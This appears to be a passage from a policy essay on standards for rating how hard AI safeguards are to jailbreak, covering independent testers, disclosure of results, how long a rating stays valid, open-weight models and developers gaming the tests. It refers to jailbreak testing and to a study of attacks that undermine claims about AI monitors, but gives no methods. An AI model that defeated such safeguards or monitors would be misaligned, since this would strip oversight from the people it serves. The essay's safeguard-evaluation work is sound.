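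Someone also has to decide which questions are harmless. Anthropic sorts cyber requests into four categories, from prohibited to benign, and still blocks a large fraction of the "low-risk dual use" category, which includes finding flaws that other tools can already find. A developer that wrote its own test set could stay under the limit by leaving out borderline questions, so the labels should come from working scientists and security staff it doesn't employ. Testers should count a diversion to a weaker model as a block but report it separately from a refusal, since the user still gets an answer. They also have to test the weaker model's answers.

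A strict limit would be unfair to the developer of a model so dangerous that broad blocking is the right choice. The GovAI report suggests relaxing restrictions for vetted researchers and adding oversight of how they use the model. A developer could then fail the draft's limit for the public version and still serve the people who lose most from the blocking. The public and vetted-researcher versions would need separate ratings, which the report also recommends for each major way of offering a model.

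### Who tests, and when a rating lapses

The dispute over Fable 5 began with a test that no agreed procedure covered. According to SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, government officials improvised, and concerns about the safeguards reached them through informal channels. A standard would define a breach before the test, and someone independent of both sides would apply that definition.

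Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) already has rules for external reviewers of its Risk Reports. A reviewing organisation must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and its reviewers must have no close personal relationship with anyone there. Its revenue and reputation also shouldn't depend entirely on AI companies continuing to work with it, which would exclude a red-teaming firm whose only clients are AI developers. The policy requires a full external review only if a report on a model that could automate AI research leaves out important information, or if the trust that helps oversee the company asks for one. The same independence rules could apply to every safeguard test.

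Independent testers can do little without access to the model. SecureBio, which assesses models before release, follows a standard called AEF-1 that it helped to write. It asks for a version of the model as close as possible to the one customers will use, and another without safety filters. A tester needs the first to measure the safeguards and the second to find out what an attacker gains by defeating them.

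Testers' incentives also affect the result. Clymer and colleagues recommend paying contractors a bonus for breaking the safeguards, replacing those who do much worse than their peers, and not hiring anyone who owns shares in the developer. They also discuss penalising testers for submitting wrong answers, since a novice who acted on a wrong answer would lose time. The penalty makes the test more realistic, but it works only if testers don't already know the answers, and in repeated tests they eventually will.

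A public rating should include the figures, the dates and the number of people who tried to break the safeguards, but not the methods they used. FAR.AI follows roughly this rule and gives an unredacted report to governments, developers and established researchers who ask for it. Naming the weakest system points attackers towards it, but they can already learn which systems are weak by trying them, whereas customers and regulators mostly can't. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* estimates that anyone could find the building blocks of some successful jailbreaks in about 15 minutes of searching. A tester could still give the developer a few weeks to fix the weaknesses before publishing the rating.

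Even a six-month rating can go out of date early. Anthropic made major changes to Fable 5's cyber and biology classifiers within about six weeks of each other. Repeating the full test after every change would be expensive. Five experts working 40 hours each would cost $25,000 at the rate above, and few people can do this work. After a minor change, the tester could instead automatically run all the known jailbreaks, new variants of them and the set of harmless questions. A new model, a redesigned classifier or a new kind of attack would require the experts again.

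Outsiders will often be the first to learn that a rating is out of date. Researchers Rich Barton-Cooper and Adam Gleave argue in AI Frontiers that people who find jailbreaks have no safe and reliable channel for reporting them to the companies. A developer that wants a rating should have to provide that channel and pass every credible report to the tester as well as to its own staff.

### Weaker models and downloadable ones

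A safeguard protects the public only while attackers can't get the same help elsewhere. On Epoch AI's index of general capability, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Once an open-weight model catches up, its safeguards are a weak substitute for the closed model's. Davies found open-weight models about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones, and their users can also remove the safeguards altogether.

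This seems to imply that a safeguard has to hold for only about four months. If so, the draft's six-month rating is longer than necessary, and an attacker with a 180-day project could wait for an open-weight model instead. But the average covers general ability, and the gap may be wider or narrower in a particular domain. In cybersecurity, open-weight models are already capable enough to be dangerous. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a report that the open-weight GLM 5.3 turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the updates. A standard should measure the gap separately for each domain, using the tasks an attacker would need to perform.

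The gap also starts again with every new model. A leading developer always has a system several months ahead of anything people can download, so it always has something to protect. A safeguard that holds for four months gives others that time to prepare, for example by fixing software or improving screening for dangerous biological orders, but the delay achieves little if nobody acts.

Developers could misuse this argument. If each company pointed to the others' weak safeguards, none would have a reason to improve its own. Anthropic's policy partly addresses this. If Anthropic judges that AI is creating a high level of risk across the industry, and justifies going ahead partly on the grounds that its own contribution is small, it must publish what it knows about competitors and how the comparison affected its decision. If that argument plays a major role, the board and the oversight trust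 must both approve the report. A safeguard standard could likewise require a developer to publish its own rating first and the comparison afterwards.

Attackers don't have to wait for a downloadable model if a closed one with weaker safeguards can give them the help they need. Suppose three models can all give that help, and breaking their safeguards costs $100, $5,000 and $50,000. Doubling the cost of breaking the strongest doesn't affect an attacker who can use the cheapest, but raising the weakest to $5,000 makes the attacker pay at least 50 times as much. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* therefore suggests that governments require a minimum standard when they buy AI systems, which would put pressure on the developers who have done the least to safeguard their models.

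Strong safeguards on the best model still matter, because weaker models often can't replace it. Anthropic concluded from its own tests that Fable 5 could give a malicious user biological capabilities unavailable anywhere else. That user's easiest route to those capabilities is to break Fable 5's safeguards. A tester should therefore publish two figures for each domain: the effort needed to break the tested model, which its developer can control, and the least effort needed to get equivalent help from any model, which matters more to the public.

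### Whether developers would game the numbers

Critics of numerical standards expect developers to improve the number instead of safety. Under the draft, a developer could do this by hiring mediocre experts, training its classifier on the test requests, or tightening its safeguards for the test and loosening them afterwards. It could also stop improving its safeguards once they reach 41 hours.

Some evidence suggests that published tests lose their value. *How far behind are open models?* found open-weight models four to six months behind on public benchmarks but eight to ten months behind on private ones. Developers may have tuned their models to the public benchmarks, though the private ones may measure different skills. F5's *Adversarial Poetry and the Efficacy of AI Guardrails* compares how safety filters perform on public and new prompts, and suggests that they may be overfitted to public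 data. F5 sells AI security products, so it has an interest in that conclusion. Even an honest tester can get a misleading result. In November 2026, the AI Security Institute published a case study of how the choice of attacks can undermine claims that AI monitors are reliable.

Hidden tests are the obvious defence. Clymer and colleagues would keep the requests from the team that builds the safeguards, and the UK institute said from the start that it would keep the details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation, according to techUK (2024). But outsiders then have to trust the tester. A compromise is to replace the requests regularly and show the retired ones to vetted reviewers, who can check whether they were fair.

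The draft's limits also make some tricks harder, because a change that helps a developer meet one limit can make another harder to meet. Blocking more requests lengthens the time to breach but also blocks more harmless questions. A filter that recognises only the reported prompts shortens the exposure window but reduces the effort ratio. A developer can still exploit any difference between the system it submits and the one it sells, so testers should buy ordinary accounts and repeat part of the test without notice.

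Secrecy cannot prevent developers from stopping at 41 hours. Publishing the measured result instead of only a pass or fail would help, because customers could then prefer 200 hours to 41. Raising the limit as the best systems improve would also help. Heavy penalties might make things worse. Karnofsky described strong pressure inside Anthropic to reach convenient conclusions when an adverse finding had serious consequences, and a numerical standard would not remove that pressure. It may be wiser to require only publication for the first year or two, and add consequences after testers have learned how developers respond.

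Vague wording is at least as easy to manipulate as a number. A developer can call its safeguards "difficult" to circumvent without changing anything, but to report 40 hours it has to find five experts who fail to circumvent them in that time. A number can also be checked against later events. If outsiders repeatedly need only a day after release to break systems rated at 40 hours, the rating method is wrong, and everyone can see by how much.
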